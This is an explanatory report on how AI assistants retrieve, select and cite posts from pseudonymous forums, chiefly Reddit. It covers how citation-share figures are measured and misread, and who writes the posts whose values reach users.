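# Whose values enter AI answers that draw on pseudonymous forums

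## How forum posts get into an assistant's answer

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, and the AI answers in Google Search, can look things up on the web before they reply. Some of the pages they find come from pseudonymous forums, where people post under lasting made-up names. Regulars may know a member's opinions well without knowing who the person is. Besides plain information, these forums contain many judgements about matters such as when to leave a job, how strict to be with a teenager, and what people owe their relatives. An assistant that draws on such posts can pass the judgements on, often to a reader who never sees the thread. Whose values reach that reader depends on who wrote the posts and how the text was processed on its way into the answer.

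### Forums, scores and moderators

Reddit consists of thousands of subreddits, each a community for one topic, such as r/personalfinance. A member starts a thread with a post, and other members reply to the post and to each other's comments. Members also vote posts and comments up or down. The score of each is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and Reddit normally shows well-liked comments near the top of a thread, where more people read and vote on them. Volunteer moderators enforce each subreddit's own rules and can remove posts, ban members and pin a comment to the top of a thread.

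Someone asking about a loan to a brother might well get different answers in r/personalfinance and r/relationship_advice. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) cites earlier research showing that subreddits differ in their norms and in the behaviour they want from members. People in the same subreddit can also hold conflicting values, so the phrase "Reddit thinks" is rarely accurate.

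Other forums work in similar ways. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, and its best-known site, Stack Overflow, is for programmers. Hacker News is a discussion site for people who work in technology. But most of the evidence concerns Reddit, partly because of its size and range. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) describes Reddit as one of the last large, open collections of mostly human conversation, where people compare chemotherapy experiences and argue about zoning.

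Reddit is also easier to study. Goyal and colleagues downloaded 337,690 threads, with 14.68 million comments and their scores, through Reddit's official interface for programs. Reddit's own assistant, Reddit Answers, searches only Reddit and lists the posts behind each answer. But findings from Reddit may not apply to a site like Stack Overflow, which discourages questions that mainly invite opinion.

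### From question to cited answer

Suppose someone types "Should I lend my brother money?" into an assistant.

The assistant may answer an advice question without searching, using only what its model learned in training. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, which a question about lending money to a brother hardly needs. Goyal and colleagues put 1,000 advice questions to two OpenAI models through the company's developer interface, with search optional. GPT-4o-mini searched for 3.6% of the questions and GPT-5 for 20.0%. Both models already had successors by then, and the developer interface is not the ChatGPT app, so ordinary users could see quite different rates.

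If the assistant searches, it first turns the question into search queries. In its guide for website owners, Google calls sending several related queries at once "query fan-out". For the loan, the queries might be "lending money to family pros and cons", "family loan agreement template" and "brother never paid me back". The wording matters because the last of these will mostly find people with a grievance. In Google's own example, a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and one of the resulting queries is "remove weeds without chemicals", which adds a preference the person never stated.

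The user's phrasing also affects the answer. Google warned in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that asking why an iguana is a good pet may produce a different response from asking why it isn't. Saved details about the user can also enter the query. If ChatGPT has stored that a user is vegan, it may search for vegan restaurants when that user asks only for restaurants nearby.

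In the next step, retrieval, the assistant fetches documents and gives them to the model. Google uses its own index and ranking. OpenAI explains that ChatGPT sometimes sends its rewritten queries to outside search companies and may send narrower ones after the initial results. The question about the brother might bring back a bank's guide to family loans, a tax office's page on gifts, a newspaper advice column and three Reddit threads. A website that blocks OpenAI's search crawler, the program that collects pages, is not eligible for ChatGPT's results.

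A Reddit thread can contain hundreds of comments, and selection determines which few appear in the answer. Reddit Answers makes part of this selection visible by quoting comments, labeling each quotation with its subreddit, and showing a panel of the threads it retrieved. A general assistant usually shows the pages it cited but not the passages it read and left out.

The model then rewrites the selected material into one answer, a step known as synthesis. A commenter may have written, "I lent my brother $2,000 and we didn't speak for a year." In the answer, this could become "Loans between siblings can cause lasting conflict." The advice is much the same, but the reader can't tell that it comes from one person's experience.

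Finally, the assistant adds citations, which link parts of the answer to web pages. ChatGPT also offers a list headed "Sources", which includes both the cited pages and other links it selects as relevant, so a thread on that list may not support any sentence in the answer. Engineers call this whole procedure retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) because the model writes from retrieved documents as well as what it learned in training.

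### Three routes for values

Values can enter an answer through training as well as retrieval. Before its release, a model learns from an enormous body of text that includes forum threads, and it picks up patterns without storing most threads word for word. Search Engine Land's *Reddit’s AI search influence goes beyond training data*, an article for search marketers, illustrates this with rock tumblers, machines for polishing stones. From many threads about them, a model can learn that buyers care about noise, cleaning and spare parts. Similarly, a model might learn that people who discuss family loans worry more about resentment than about interest. The article has no measurements to support its example, but the distinction between training and retrieval is sound. Klonick and DiResta also treat the two as separate pipelines, because what a model learned from is not necessarily what it looks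 up.

The forum posts an assistant finds through search can change much faster than what its model learned from forums in training. Reddit's share of ChatGPT Search citations averaged 3.83% from July 18 to August 7, 2026, and 0.52% a week later, according to figures from the tracking firm Promptwatch in Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). The drop did not remove what the models had already learned from Reddit.

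It can be hard to tell from outside whether a given line in an answer came from training data or retrieval. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results, once produced a pizza recipe with glue in it. The Columbia Journalism Review cites the recipe as a case of Reddit jokes being presented as information, and blames Reddit's prominence in training data. Retrieval is at least as likely, since Google builds AI Overviews to rely on top web results.

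The remaining route is the developer's behaviour rules. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can. A hint is enough to override some defaults. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, which lifts the default against swearing even though the user never mentioned swearing. Users can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity only with an explicit instruction. If a user's messages suggest that they distrust their brother, the model may adapt its tone but should keep the facts the same.

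Some of these rules have plain moral content. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer supplies the plan and mentions the industry's heavy regulation, while the answer that OpenAI marks as a violation opens with ethical questions. The example reflects a view about how far an assistant should judge its users, and that view was chosen by OpenAI's staff rather than by the members of any forum. Applied to the loan, it would favour practical help over a lecture on family duty. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* also calls for thoughtful answers to politically or culturally sensitive questions, without promoting any agenda. OpenAI accepts that greater intelligence will not settle such questions, because people disagree about what is right. It also concedes that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

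Developers teach these rules partly through further training, so the routes overlap in method. The values in training text and retrieved pages come from forum members and other writers, while those in behaviour rules come from a company's own decisions. The routes can also affect the same answer. When AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, was still an experiment in 2025, Google designed it to avoid seeming to take a position on disputed topics. Google also warned that if the vast majority of material on the web represents one view, the responses may reflect that imbalance. A neutrality rule therefore does not remove the slant of the material that the assistant retrieves.

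### Factual and normative stance

A factual stance is an answer's position on what is true, such as "A written agreement makes a loan easier to enforce." A normative stance is its position on what is good, right, acceptable or advisable, such as "You should help your brother even if he may never pay you back."

A lawyer can check the claim about written agreements against statutes and court decisions, and if a hundred forum members deny it, they are wrong. The claim about helping a brother can't be checked this way, because it depends on how much weight someone gives to loyalty, fairness and their own security, and careful people weigh these differently. A hundred posts in favour of it show that the posters hold that view, but not that the reader should.

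Many sentences both make a factual claim and give advice. "Lending money to family ruins relationships" is phrased as a fact, and most readers will take it as advice. The claim is unreliable when it comes from forum posts, because people whose relatives repaid them on time probably have less reason to start a thread. An answer can also favor one side without using the word "should", for instance by listing six ways loans go wrong and mentioning only once that many borrowers repay.

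### Reporting a view and endorsing it

An assistant that writes "Several commenters in r/personalfinance advise treating the money as a gift" is reporting the advice. If it writes "Treat the money as a gift," it is endorsing the advice by giving it as its own. Whether a report is accurate doesn't depend on whether the advice is good. If two commenters gave the advice and twenty argued against it, "several commenters advise" is a misleading account of the thread.

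An assistant that states a forum post's advice as its own is still endorsing it, even if it links to the post. A reader who sees "Treat the money as a gift" followed by a small Reddit link sees a recommendation that appears to have backing, and would have to open the thread to find out whether the link leads to a tax adviser's explanation or an angry sister's post.

Product design can show whether an answer is reporting a forum post or endorsing it. Budaraju (2026), in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, announced that Google's AI responses would include previews of online discussions, with a writer's name, handle or community beside the link. Someone who wants to photograph the northern lights might see quotations about exposure time under the name of the photography forum they came from, which is reporting. Reddit Answers mixes reporting and endorsement. Goyal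 and colleagues describe quotations that carry their subreddit's name, surrounded by prose that addresses the user in a narrator's voice. Rewriting a comment tends to make it read more like an endorsement, because once the "I" is gone, little remains to show that one person is speaking. For example, the suggestion to put glue in pizza would have been harmless in a sentence that began "One Reddit user joked".

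### What a citation can show

A link to a Reddit thread under the advice about the brother is good evidence that the assistant found the thread and used it in writing the answer, but it does not show how much the thread affected the advice. The model might have advised against the loan anyway, based on what it learned in training, and then linked a thread that happened to agree. Or a thread might have changed the advice even though the assistant cited only the bank's guide. Counting links to Reddit cannot distinguish these cases. Search Engine Land adds that a citation does not prove that a model favors Reddit over the rest of the web, or that its makers trained it on Reddit.

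A cited source can also fail to support the sentence before it. OpenAI tells users that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises them to check the sources. Goyal and colleagues used two methods to check whether the comments that Reddit Answers cites support its claims. The results differed too much to give a reliable error rate, but with each method they found claims that had no basis in the cited comments.

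Citation counts measure how often a site appears in answers, not how much it influences them. To measure influence, a researcher needs to change the retrieved material and see whether the answer changes. For example, they could ask about the brother with and without giving the model the Reddit thread, then compare the advice.

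## How much of what assistants cite comes from forums

Reddit is among the most-cited sites in several AI assistants, but even where it ranks first, most citations go to other sites. Much of the impression that forums dominate comes from one number. About one in fifteen citations in Perplexity, an AI search assistant, led to Reddit. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Mostly Source Wikipedia; Google AI Overviews Mostly Source Reddit* (June 2025) listed Reddit as Perplexity's top source "at 46.7%", which most readers would take to mean nearly half of its citations.

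### Three ways to count

A site's citation share can be a percentage of three different things:

- Share of all citations = citations to the site ÷ citations to all sites
- Share among the top N sites = citations to the site ÷ citations to the N most-cited sites
- Share of answers = answers that cite the site at least once ÷ all answers

Suppose a researcher asks an assistant 100 questions and gets ten citations with each answer, or 1,000 in total. Reddit receives 60 of them, spread over 24 answers. The ten most-cited sites, including Reddit, receive 120. Reddit then accounts for 6% of all citations (60 ÷ 1,000) and 50% of citations to the top ten sites (60 ÷ 120), and it appears in 24% of answers (24 ÷ 100). The top-ten figure is higher because it leaves out the other 880 citations, which go to many smaller sites.

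The share of answers that link to Reddit comes closest to what a reader experiences, since a single thread can supply the advice in an answer. But this share depends on how many links the assistant gives. An answer with fifteen links is more likely to include one to Reddit than an answer with five, even if Reddit's share of all citations is the same.

The result can also depend on which answers are counted. If the assistant in the example had answered another 100 questions without searching, Reddit would appear in 12% of answers, while the other two percentages would stay the same. In *Top ChatGPT Citations by Domain*, Promptwatch says it counts only ChatGPT answers for which a web search ran. It describes one chart on that page as the percentage of ChatGPT responses that cite social platforms, with Reddit typically at 2–4%. News reports give very similar Promptwatch numbers as a share of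 citations. Since an answer usually has several links, the two measures should differ clearly, so one of the descriptions is probably imprecise.

### Where the 46.7% came from

The number came from Profound (2025), a marketing-analytics firm that tracks how brands appear in AI answers. In a version revised in August 2025, Profound gives two measures for its dataset of 680 million citations from August 2024 to June 2025.

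| Product | Reddit's share of all citations | Reddit's share among the ten most-cited sites |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.8% | 11.3% |
| Google AI Overviews | 2.2% | 21.0% |
| Perplexity | 6.6% | 46.7% |

Perplexity's ten most-cited sites together received about 14% of its citations, including 6.6% for Reddit, a little under half of that total. Search Engine Roundtable had published the right-hand column without saying what total its percentages were based on.

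Later in 2025, Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* reported a new Profound count of more than a billion citations across ten products, from September 14 to October 14. Reddit's share was 6.3% in Perplexity, 2.3% in AI Overviews and 1.2% in ChatGPT. Axios does not name the denominator, but it compares ChatGPT's 1.2% with 1.8% in June, which is the share of all citations in Profound's earlier table. The comparable earlier figure for Perplexity is therefore 6.6%, so Reddit's share there hardly changed. Comparing 6.3% with 46.7% would wrongly suggest a collapse.

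Profound's lists contain few forums besides Reddit. Quora, a question-and-answer site, had 1.5% of all citations in AI Overviews, while Stack Exchange and Hacker News did not reach the top ten in any of the three products. Most of the forum citations counted in these lists are therefore to Reddit. The true total for forums must be somewhat higher, because top-ten lists leave out thousands of sites, including small hobby and patient forums.

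### ChatGPT in 2025

ChatGPT's figures moved far more that year than Perplexity's. MarTech's *ChatGPT traffic to websites is down 52% in a month* reported that Reddit citations had grown 87% since July 23, 2025, and made up more than 10% of all ChatGPT citations, while Wikipedia's share had risen to nearly 13%. Then in September, according to Klonick and DiResta, Reddit's share fell from roughly 10% to around 2%.

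Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025) measured the fall as a change in the share of answers that cited Reddit. Semrush, which sells search-marketing software, ran more than 230,000 prompts and took weekly snapshots from mid-July to mid-October. ChatGPT cited Reddit in close to 60% of answers in early August and around 10% by mid-September. The 60% figure is compatible with Reddit receiving 10% of all citations. Both would be true if every answer had six links and six in ten answers included one link to Reddit.

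The drop in Profound's data, from 1.8% to 1.2%, looks mild by comparison, largely because it starts in June, before the summer surge. So Axios could report that ChatGPT was citing Reddit "only slightly less" while other trackers were describing a collapse.

The best-known explanation for the fall is that Google stopped supporting "num=100", a setting that let programs fetch 100 search results in one request, around September 10. Companies that collect and resell Google's results had relied on it. If OpenAI bought results from such a company, Reddit threads far down Google's rankings would no longer have reached ChatGPT. Kevin Indig, an adviser to the software-review company G2, thought this was the likely cause, according to *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* (Southern, 2026).

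Semrush's Sergei Rogulin doubts that the change fully explains the fall in Reddit citations. Reddit ranks in Google for about 263 million search terms, and only 34% of those rankings lie between positions 21 and 100. Losing a third of the rankings would not remove four-fifths of the citations. The comparison is rough, since rankings and citations measure different things and a reseller limited to ten results would also lose positions 11 to 20. But the change also seems unlikely to explain why the proportion of ChatGPT answers citing Wikipedia fell from roughly 55% to less than 20% at about the same time. Wikipedia tends to rank near the top of Google's results, where the change would have made little difference.

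Rogulin's theory is that OpenAI deliberately cut back on a few heavily cited sites, to make answers less biased toward them and harder to manipulate. That would explain why citations of both Reddit and Wikipedia fell, and why Semrush saw no comparable fall in Perplexity or Google's AI Mode. OpenAI gave no public explanation, so the only evidence for the theory is this pattern of citations.

### ChatGPT in 2026

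Reddit's citations later recovered. BrightEdge, another search-marketing firm, reported in *Reddit's breakout year in search* (2026) that these citations grew 84% across AI products between February and July 2026. In May, ChatGPT cited Reddit more than Wikipedia for the first time in BrightEdge's data.

Reddit's share of ChatGPT Search citations then fell again, from 3.83% to 0.52%, a relative drop of 86%. According to Southern's description of Promptwatch's data, the share fell from just under 4% to around 2.5% on August 8, then below 1% on August 14. Axios reported that over the same period, Reddit citations fell by 11% in Google AI Overviews and by 31% in AI Mode. These are also relative drops, so a site with 3% of citations would fall to about 2.7% after an 11% drop and 2.1% after a 31% drop.

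On the same day, August 8, ChatGPT changed how it searches. Adding the operator "site:" and a web address to a query limits the results to that site. Promptwatch found that such queries jumped in one day from 0.37% to 16.8% of the background searches ChatGPT runs while composing answers. *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* (2026), a note on the website of the search marketer Suganthan Mohanadasan, illustrates the possible effect with a search for the best running shoes. Restricting that search to runnersworld.com excludes any Reddit threads an open search might find.

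The programmer Simon Willison connects the change with the release of GPT-5.6. In *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale* (2026), he regards Promptwatch's reports as credible hints of design changes that outsiders cannot otherwise see. Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries* suggests that the restricted searches may be meant to keep out spam.

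The timing fits only the smaller drop. Restricted searches stayed at about 16–17% of background queries after August 8, so they don't explain why Reddit's share fell again six days later. The login that Reddit began requiring in July on old.reddit.com, an older version of its site, came weeks too early, though some people blamed it for the decline. OpenAI also has access to Reddit's posts through a licensing deal, so a login page need not have stopped it.

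Part of the drop may also be a measurement error. Promptwatch's co-founder Klaas Foppen said that a fault in data collection could not be ruled out and that the size of the drop was provisional. Canopy Management, an agency for Amazon sellers, saw the same drop in its own weekly tracking of roughly 98 questions about choosing an Amazon agency. That is a narrow check, but an error confined to Promptwatch is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop. According to the marketing agency Something Inc., OpenAI told reporters that it sets no fixed level of visibility for any site and that ChatGPT still cites Reddit, which does not settle how much of the drop was real.

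*ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) documents a case in which ChatGPT searched one subreddit, going back 3,650 days, and drew six of the answer's eight citations from it. Reddit's average share can therefore be near 0.5% even when some answers rely mostly on one community. For someone who receives such an answer, that community's norms matter much more than the average.

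### The picture in November 2026

The software firm Ahrefs publishes a monthly ranking that uses yet another denominator. Ong (2025), in *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)*, gives each site's share of all citations to the top 50 sites, for questions asked in the United States. In the November 3, 2026 update, Wikipedia leads with 10.1%, followed by Reddit with 6.2% and the product-testing organization Consumer Reports with 4.4%. Reddit's citations fell 32% from the previous month, while Wikipedia's rose 3%.

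The Ahrefs table shows that Reddit was still ChatGPT's second most-cited site in that sample, well after August, but Reddit's 6.2% does not show that it had recovered from 0.52%. The 6.2% is a share of citations to the top 50 sites, and converting it to a share of all citations requires knowing how much of the total went to those sites. If it was 30%, Reddit had just under 2% of all citations. Even then, the two figures would not show a trend, because the two firms ask different questions.

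Citations to other kinds of sites show such swings too. Crowe reports in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (November 16, 2026) that ChatGPT's citations to some major publishers fell by up to 90% while those publishers' Google rankings held steady. A sharp fall in Reddit's share is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI has singled out forums.

Citations can also understate how much forum text an assistant retrieves. Ahrefs analyzed 1.4 million ChatGPT prompts and found that ChatGPT often retrieved pages from a dedicated Reddit source but rarely cited them, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Often Retrieves But Rarely Cites Reddit Pages, Data Shows*. If OpenAI changed only which retrieved pages ChatGPT cites, Reddit's share of citations could fall sharply even if ChatGPT still retrieved as many threads as before.

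### Shopping questions

Forums get their highest share of citations on questions about things to buy. The marketing agency Tinuiti, working with Profound, tracked prompts with "high commercial intent" in nine industries and seven AI products over four months. Search Engine Land's *AI citation data shows there is no universal top source for brands*, written by a Tinuiti director, gives the results for January 2026. Reddit received 24% of citations in Perplexity, more than 5% in ChatGPT and 0.1% in Gemini, Google's assistant. Across the AI products, it received 10% of citations for apparel and 2% for transportation and logistics.

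Perplexity's 24% is almost four times the 6.3% that Profound found the previous autumn. Some of the difference may be real growth, since Tinuiti reports that Reddit's share rose by at least 73% between October and January across the categories and products it tracked. But a 73% rise would bring 6.3% only to about 11%, so the focus on shopping questions probably explains part of the rest.

Google's products also differ from one another. In January, Reddit received 44% of the social-media citations in AI Overviews and 5% of those in Gemini. These percentages count only social-media citations, a fourth denominator, and can mislead as easily as the top-ten shares. According to Tinuiti's *AI Citation Trends Report*, social media accounted for just over 3% of Gemini's citations, and 5% of 3% is close to Reddit's 0.1% share of all Gemini citations.

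### Health, politics and the environment

Academic researchers have looked at less commercial questions. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions written by real users to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They used the websites ordinary users see, with ChatGPT's web search switched on. Of the questions, 257 were about health, 175 about politics and 280 about the environment. Users had asked, for instance, whether children should get their second measles vaccine early during an outbreak.

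The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations, and most of the remaining sites appeared only once or twice. Reddit and YouTube were the only social media sites in the top 25. Together they received 8.8% of the citations to those 25 sites, while government sites received 33.0%. As a share of all citations, Reddit received 1.59%, YouTube 0.50%, and the government sites in the top 25 about 8%.

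On either measure, the government sites had nearly four times as many citations as the two social media sites. But almost half of the government citations led to PubMed and PubMed Central, US government databases of medical research, which mostly hold papers by university and hospital researchers. Advice from officials therefore had a smaller lead over Reddit than the category totals suggest.

Most of the audit concerns text written by AI. Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the cited pages through Pangram, which detects such text, and it flagged about 16% of the pages they could read. It flagged 61 of 520 Reddit pages, or 12%. The true proportions may be higher, because in their test Pangram missed nearly a third of 105 articles from news sites known for AI-generated text. Some forum citations therefore lead to text that no forum member wrote, even if a member posted it.

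The 1.59% is an average over four assistants and three topics. Environmental questions weigh most heavily in it because they were the most numerous and drew the most citations, about 11 per answer compared with 8 for health and politics. They came from users of a chatbot built to answer from scientific climate reports, and such questions leave little room for personal experience. Reddit's share for health or politics alone could be quite different.

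BrightEdge's *Reddit Citation Patterns in AI Search* sorts ChatGPT's Reddit citations by type of prompt, but this breakdown doesn't fill the gap because it doesn't show what share of the citations in each subject went to Reddit. Of the Reddit citations, 43% came from general information prompts, 32% from how-to questions, 10% from finance, 8% from health and 7% from requests for recommendations. The health figure would mean that ChatGPT cited Reddit unusually often for health if only 2% of BrightEdge's prompts were about health, but unusually rarely if 20% were.

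Reddit's rank can also change with the subject. LinkedIn, where people post under their real names, was the most-cited site for professional questions, according to Profound data in Axios' *LinkedIn is becoming a top source for AI chatbots* (2026).

### Who does the counting

Apart from the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos, these counts come from firms that sell marketing data or services. According to the research firm Sacra, Profound sends thousands of structured prompts a day to the major assistants to see how they treat its clients' brands. Promptwatch gets its data by tracking more than 3,000 websites. Willison points out that such firms publish their totals as part of their own marketing.

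The firms also have a commercial interest in what they measure. A firm that sells advice on how to appear in AI answers gains from both a surge and a collapse in citations, since either gives clients a reason to buy. Profound's analysis of more than 4 billion citations, which named Reddit the leading source of human content for AI answers, began when Reddit asked Profound which posts and comments were most influential. Semrush owns Search Engine Land, which reports on this market. These interests don't show that the numbers are wrong, and several firms saw the same fall in September 2025.

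The choice of questions matters more here. A shoe company will pay to know what ChatGPT says about the best running shoes, but few companies will pay to know what it says about lending money to a brother. Changes over time in one firm's data can therefore be good evidence about the questions that firm tracks, but they are poor evidence about how often forums appear in answers on family, work or moral conflict.

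None of these counts includes a separate share for personal advice. Forums might well appear more often there than in answers about health, because government agencies publish guidance on health but not on questions such as whether to forgive a brother's debt. But the two OpenAI models that Goyal and colleagues tested answered most advice questions without searching, so those answers had no citations to count.

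## Who writes the posts

Surveys and audience counts describe a forum's visitors, most of whom write nothing. In the United States, Reddit's users are younger, better educated and more Democratic than the population as a whole, though they are no longer mainly young men. Researchers know much less about the minority who write the posts.

### Reddit's users

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,511 US adults between January 30 and June 18, 2026, and 25% said they used Reddit. The rate varied widely between groups:

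| Characteristic | Percentage of each group that uses Reddit |
|---|---|
| Age | 18–29: 40%; 30–49: 35%; 50–64: 18%; 65 and over: 6% |
| Sex | Men: 27%; women: 23% |
| Education | High school or less: 12%; some college: 27%; college graduates: 36% |
| Household income | Under $30,000: 16%; $100,000 or more: 36% |
| Area | Urban: 27%; suburban: 29%; rural: 16% |
| Party, including people who lean toward it | Republicans: 20%; Democrats: 32% |

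Reddit use now differs less by sex than by any other characteristic in the table. At these rates, about 54% of adult users are men, assuming equal numbers of men and women in the population. College graduates are three times as likely to use Reddit as people who stopped at high school.

Most of the adult users are 30 or older. Roughly a fifth of US adults are under 30, and a third are between 30 and 49. At the survey's rates, under-30s make up a little under a third of adult users, and people aged 30 to 49 make up almost half. The survey leaves out teenagers, who would lower the average age.

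Reddit's overall audience is close to balanced between men and women, but men are more likely to get news there. According to Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026), 12% of men and 6% of women regularly get news on Reddit. The site's audience for news and politics may therefore still be mostly male. Its news audience also leans Democratic, with Pew finding in August 2025 that 12% of Democrats and 7% of Republicans regularly got news there.

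Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2024), still called Reddit "male-skewed" in November 2024. About a year later, Eastern Eye's *Reddit overtakes TikTok to become UK's fourth most popular social media platform* reported that more than half of Reddit's British users were women, with growing interest in subreddits on skincare, parenting and football. It also cited Ofcom data showing that Reddit reached three in five British internet users, up from a third in 2023. Ofcom's figure includes people who followed a single search result to the site, many of whom would probably tell a pollster that they don't use Reddit, so it doesn't show that Reddit is more than twice as popular in Britain as in the United States.

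Much of the British growth came from people reading in a web browser. Ipsos' *Did you know that Reddit is the fourth biggest social media platform* reports that web visitors rose by 77% in the two years to November 2025, while users of Reddit's app rose by 25%. New readers also leave old threads unchanged. When ChatGPT searches ten years of a subreddit, as it did in the case Mohanadasan documented, it can retrieve advice from a time when the membership was quite different.

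In Stack Overflow's 2022 survey of more than 70,000 developers, about 92% of respondents were men. Respondents chose to fill in a long questionnaire, so the figure for all visitors could differ. Hacker News doesn't ask new members for their age or sex, so outsiders can do little more than guess at either.

### Readers, posters and heavy posters

Only people who log in to Reddit can post, comment or vote, so the number of logged-in users is a rough upper limit on how many visitors could be writing. From April to June 2026, Reddit averaged 130.3 million users a day, of whom 52.6 million were logged in and 77.7 million were not, according to Reddit figures reported by the advertising news site PPC Land. About 60% of a typical day's visitors were therefore only reading.

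Many visitors also come rarely. EMARKETER's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* gives 514.6 million weekly users for the same quarter. Dividing seven days of daily users by that number shows that the average weekly user came on fewer than two days a week.

Reddit's management said that it would stop reporting logged-in and logged-out users separately from the third quarter of 2026, so outsiders will no longer be able to track the split (Webull, *Reddit (RDDT) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Reddit also warned that continued losses of search traffic could cut its daily users by a low-double-digit percentage in the fourth quarter (Rijo, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, 2026). People who arrive from a search engine are often not logged in, so Reddit could lose many readers and still keep nearly all its writers.

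Logged-in members don't contribute equally either. Trevor van Mierlo's *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* (2014) covers four support forums for people dealing with problem drinking, depression, panic disorder or smoking. On average, the most active 1% of members wrote about three-quarters of the posts, and the least active 90% wrote less than 2%.

Posting may be less concentrated on Reddit than on these small forums, because Reddit has many more casual commenters. But if the pattern is roughly similar, an accurate survey of Reddit's users could still poorly describe the people who write most of its posts. A forum for people who want to stop drinking might have thousands of members who visited twice and a few dozen who answer newcomers every evening. An assistant that retrieves the forum's threads will mostly find the views of those few dozen.

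### From membership to text

A group's share of the text on a forum depends on how many members it has and how much each of them posts:

Group's share of the text = (its share of members × its posting rate) ÷ (the sum of that product over all groups)

The posting rate is the average number of posts per member in a given period. A researcher interested in the amount of text could count words instead of posts, since an assistant can quote more from a long comment.

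In an invented forum of 1,000 members, 600 are under 40 and write six posts a year each, and the other 400 are older and write two each. The younger members write 3,600 posts a year and the older ones 800, so 60% of the members write 82% of the posts. Younger members' posts outnumber older members' by 4.5 to 1 because there are 1.5 times as many younger members and each posts three times as often.

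A minority of members can also write most of the posts if they post more often than the rest. If the 400 older members wrote six posts a year and the 600 younger ones wrote two, the older members would write two-thirds of the posts.

Each party's share of Reddit posts depends on how often its supporters post as well as how many of them use the site. If US Democrats and Republicans are equally numerous, the survey figures imply that Democrats make up about 62% of the Reddit users in the two groups (32 ÷ 52). They would also write 62% of the two groups' posts if both groups posted equally often. If Democrats posted twice as often as Republicans, they would write 76%, and if Republicans posted 1.6 times as often as Democrats, each group would write half. The survey measured whether people use Reddit, not how much they post there, so it doesn't show which of these cases is closest to the truth.

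An average posting rate can depend on very few people. In the first example, the younger members would have the same average of six posts a year if 594 of them wrote nothing and the other six wrote 600 each. The group's share of the text would still be 82%, but it would contain the views of only six people.

### What a made-up name allows and prevents

Some posts exist only because their authors can hide who they are. A person who would never mention a gambling debt at work, or a wish to stop speaking to a parent, may describe it at length under a made-up name. Reddit members sometimes open a "throwaway" account for a single sensitive post. De Choudhury and De studied such accounts in *Mental Health Discourse on reddit* (2014). They found that people in subreddits on mental illness discussed everything from everyday difficulties to specific questions about diagnosis and treatment, and that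 throwaway accounts drew more involved and more emotionally engaged replies.

An assistant that retrieves pseudonymous threads can pass on experience that rarely reaches a newspaper or a government website. Someone who has hidden a debt from their spouse may find a post by another person who did the same, describing how the conversation with their spouse went. People can also state opinions that would lose them friends or a job, and on some subjects their posts may reflect what they think more faithfully than what they say under their real names. But people with a reason for secrecy will be more common in such threads than in the population.

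Made-up names also rule out the usual way of correcting a skewed sample. If graduates make up half of a survey's respondents but only 35% of the population, the pollster can count each graduate as 0.7 of a person (35 ÷ 50) and give everyone else more weight. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) describes such weighting by gender, race and ethnicity, education and other categories. A Reddit comment comes with a username, a date and a score, and nobody can calculate a demographic weight from those.

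In relationship subreddits, people asking for advice often give their age and sex in the first line, but those who answer rarely do. Software can estimate these traits from writing style, but it will tend to be wrong about people who write unlike others of their age or sex. One person may also have several accounts, and some accounts belong to paid promoters, so it can be unclear how many people wrote a set of comments.

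A lasting pseudonym partly makes up for not knowing who wrote a post, at least for people reading the forum itself. Someone who wonders about a piece of marriage advice can often open the writer's earlier posts, and may learn that the writer is sixteen. When an AI assistant includes that advice in its own answer, most readers will never check who wrote it.

### Estimating a community's leanings

Even without identities, researchers can estimate how subreddits differ in age, sex and politics. Waller and Anderson did so in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2021. They used 5.1 billion comments made over 14 years in about 10,000 subreddits. Their method relies on which accounts comment where and ignores what the comments say. It has four steps:

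1. Software gives every subreddit a position in a space with many dimensions, so that two subreddits lie close together if similar sets of people comment in them.
2. The researchers choose two subreddits that differ mainly in the trait they want to measure. For US politics, they chose r/democrats and r/Conservative.
3. The software looks for other pairs that are close in subject but differ in the same direction. Averaging the differences within all the pairs gives a line from left to right.
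4. The position of any subreddit along that line is its political score.

r/AskMen and r/AskWomen give a similar line for gender, and r/teenagers and r/RedditForGrownups give one for age. A subreddit about fishing can receive a political score even if nobody there mentions politics. Its score will be to the right if its commenters overlap more with conservative communities than commenters in comparable subreddits do.

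This method has an advantage over surveys for studying AI answers, because it describes commenters rather than all visitors. It also works for single communities, which is useful when an assistant takes most of an answer from one subreddit.

But the scores only compare subreddits with each other. Since Reddit's US users lean Democratic, a subreddit in the middle of Reddit's political range could well be to the left of the middle of American opinion. Commenting also counts as a sign of belonging, although some people visit a community to argue with it. And each score covers a whole subreddit, so it can't be used to tell whether the comment an assistant quoted came from a typical member or a dissenter.

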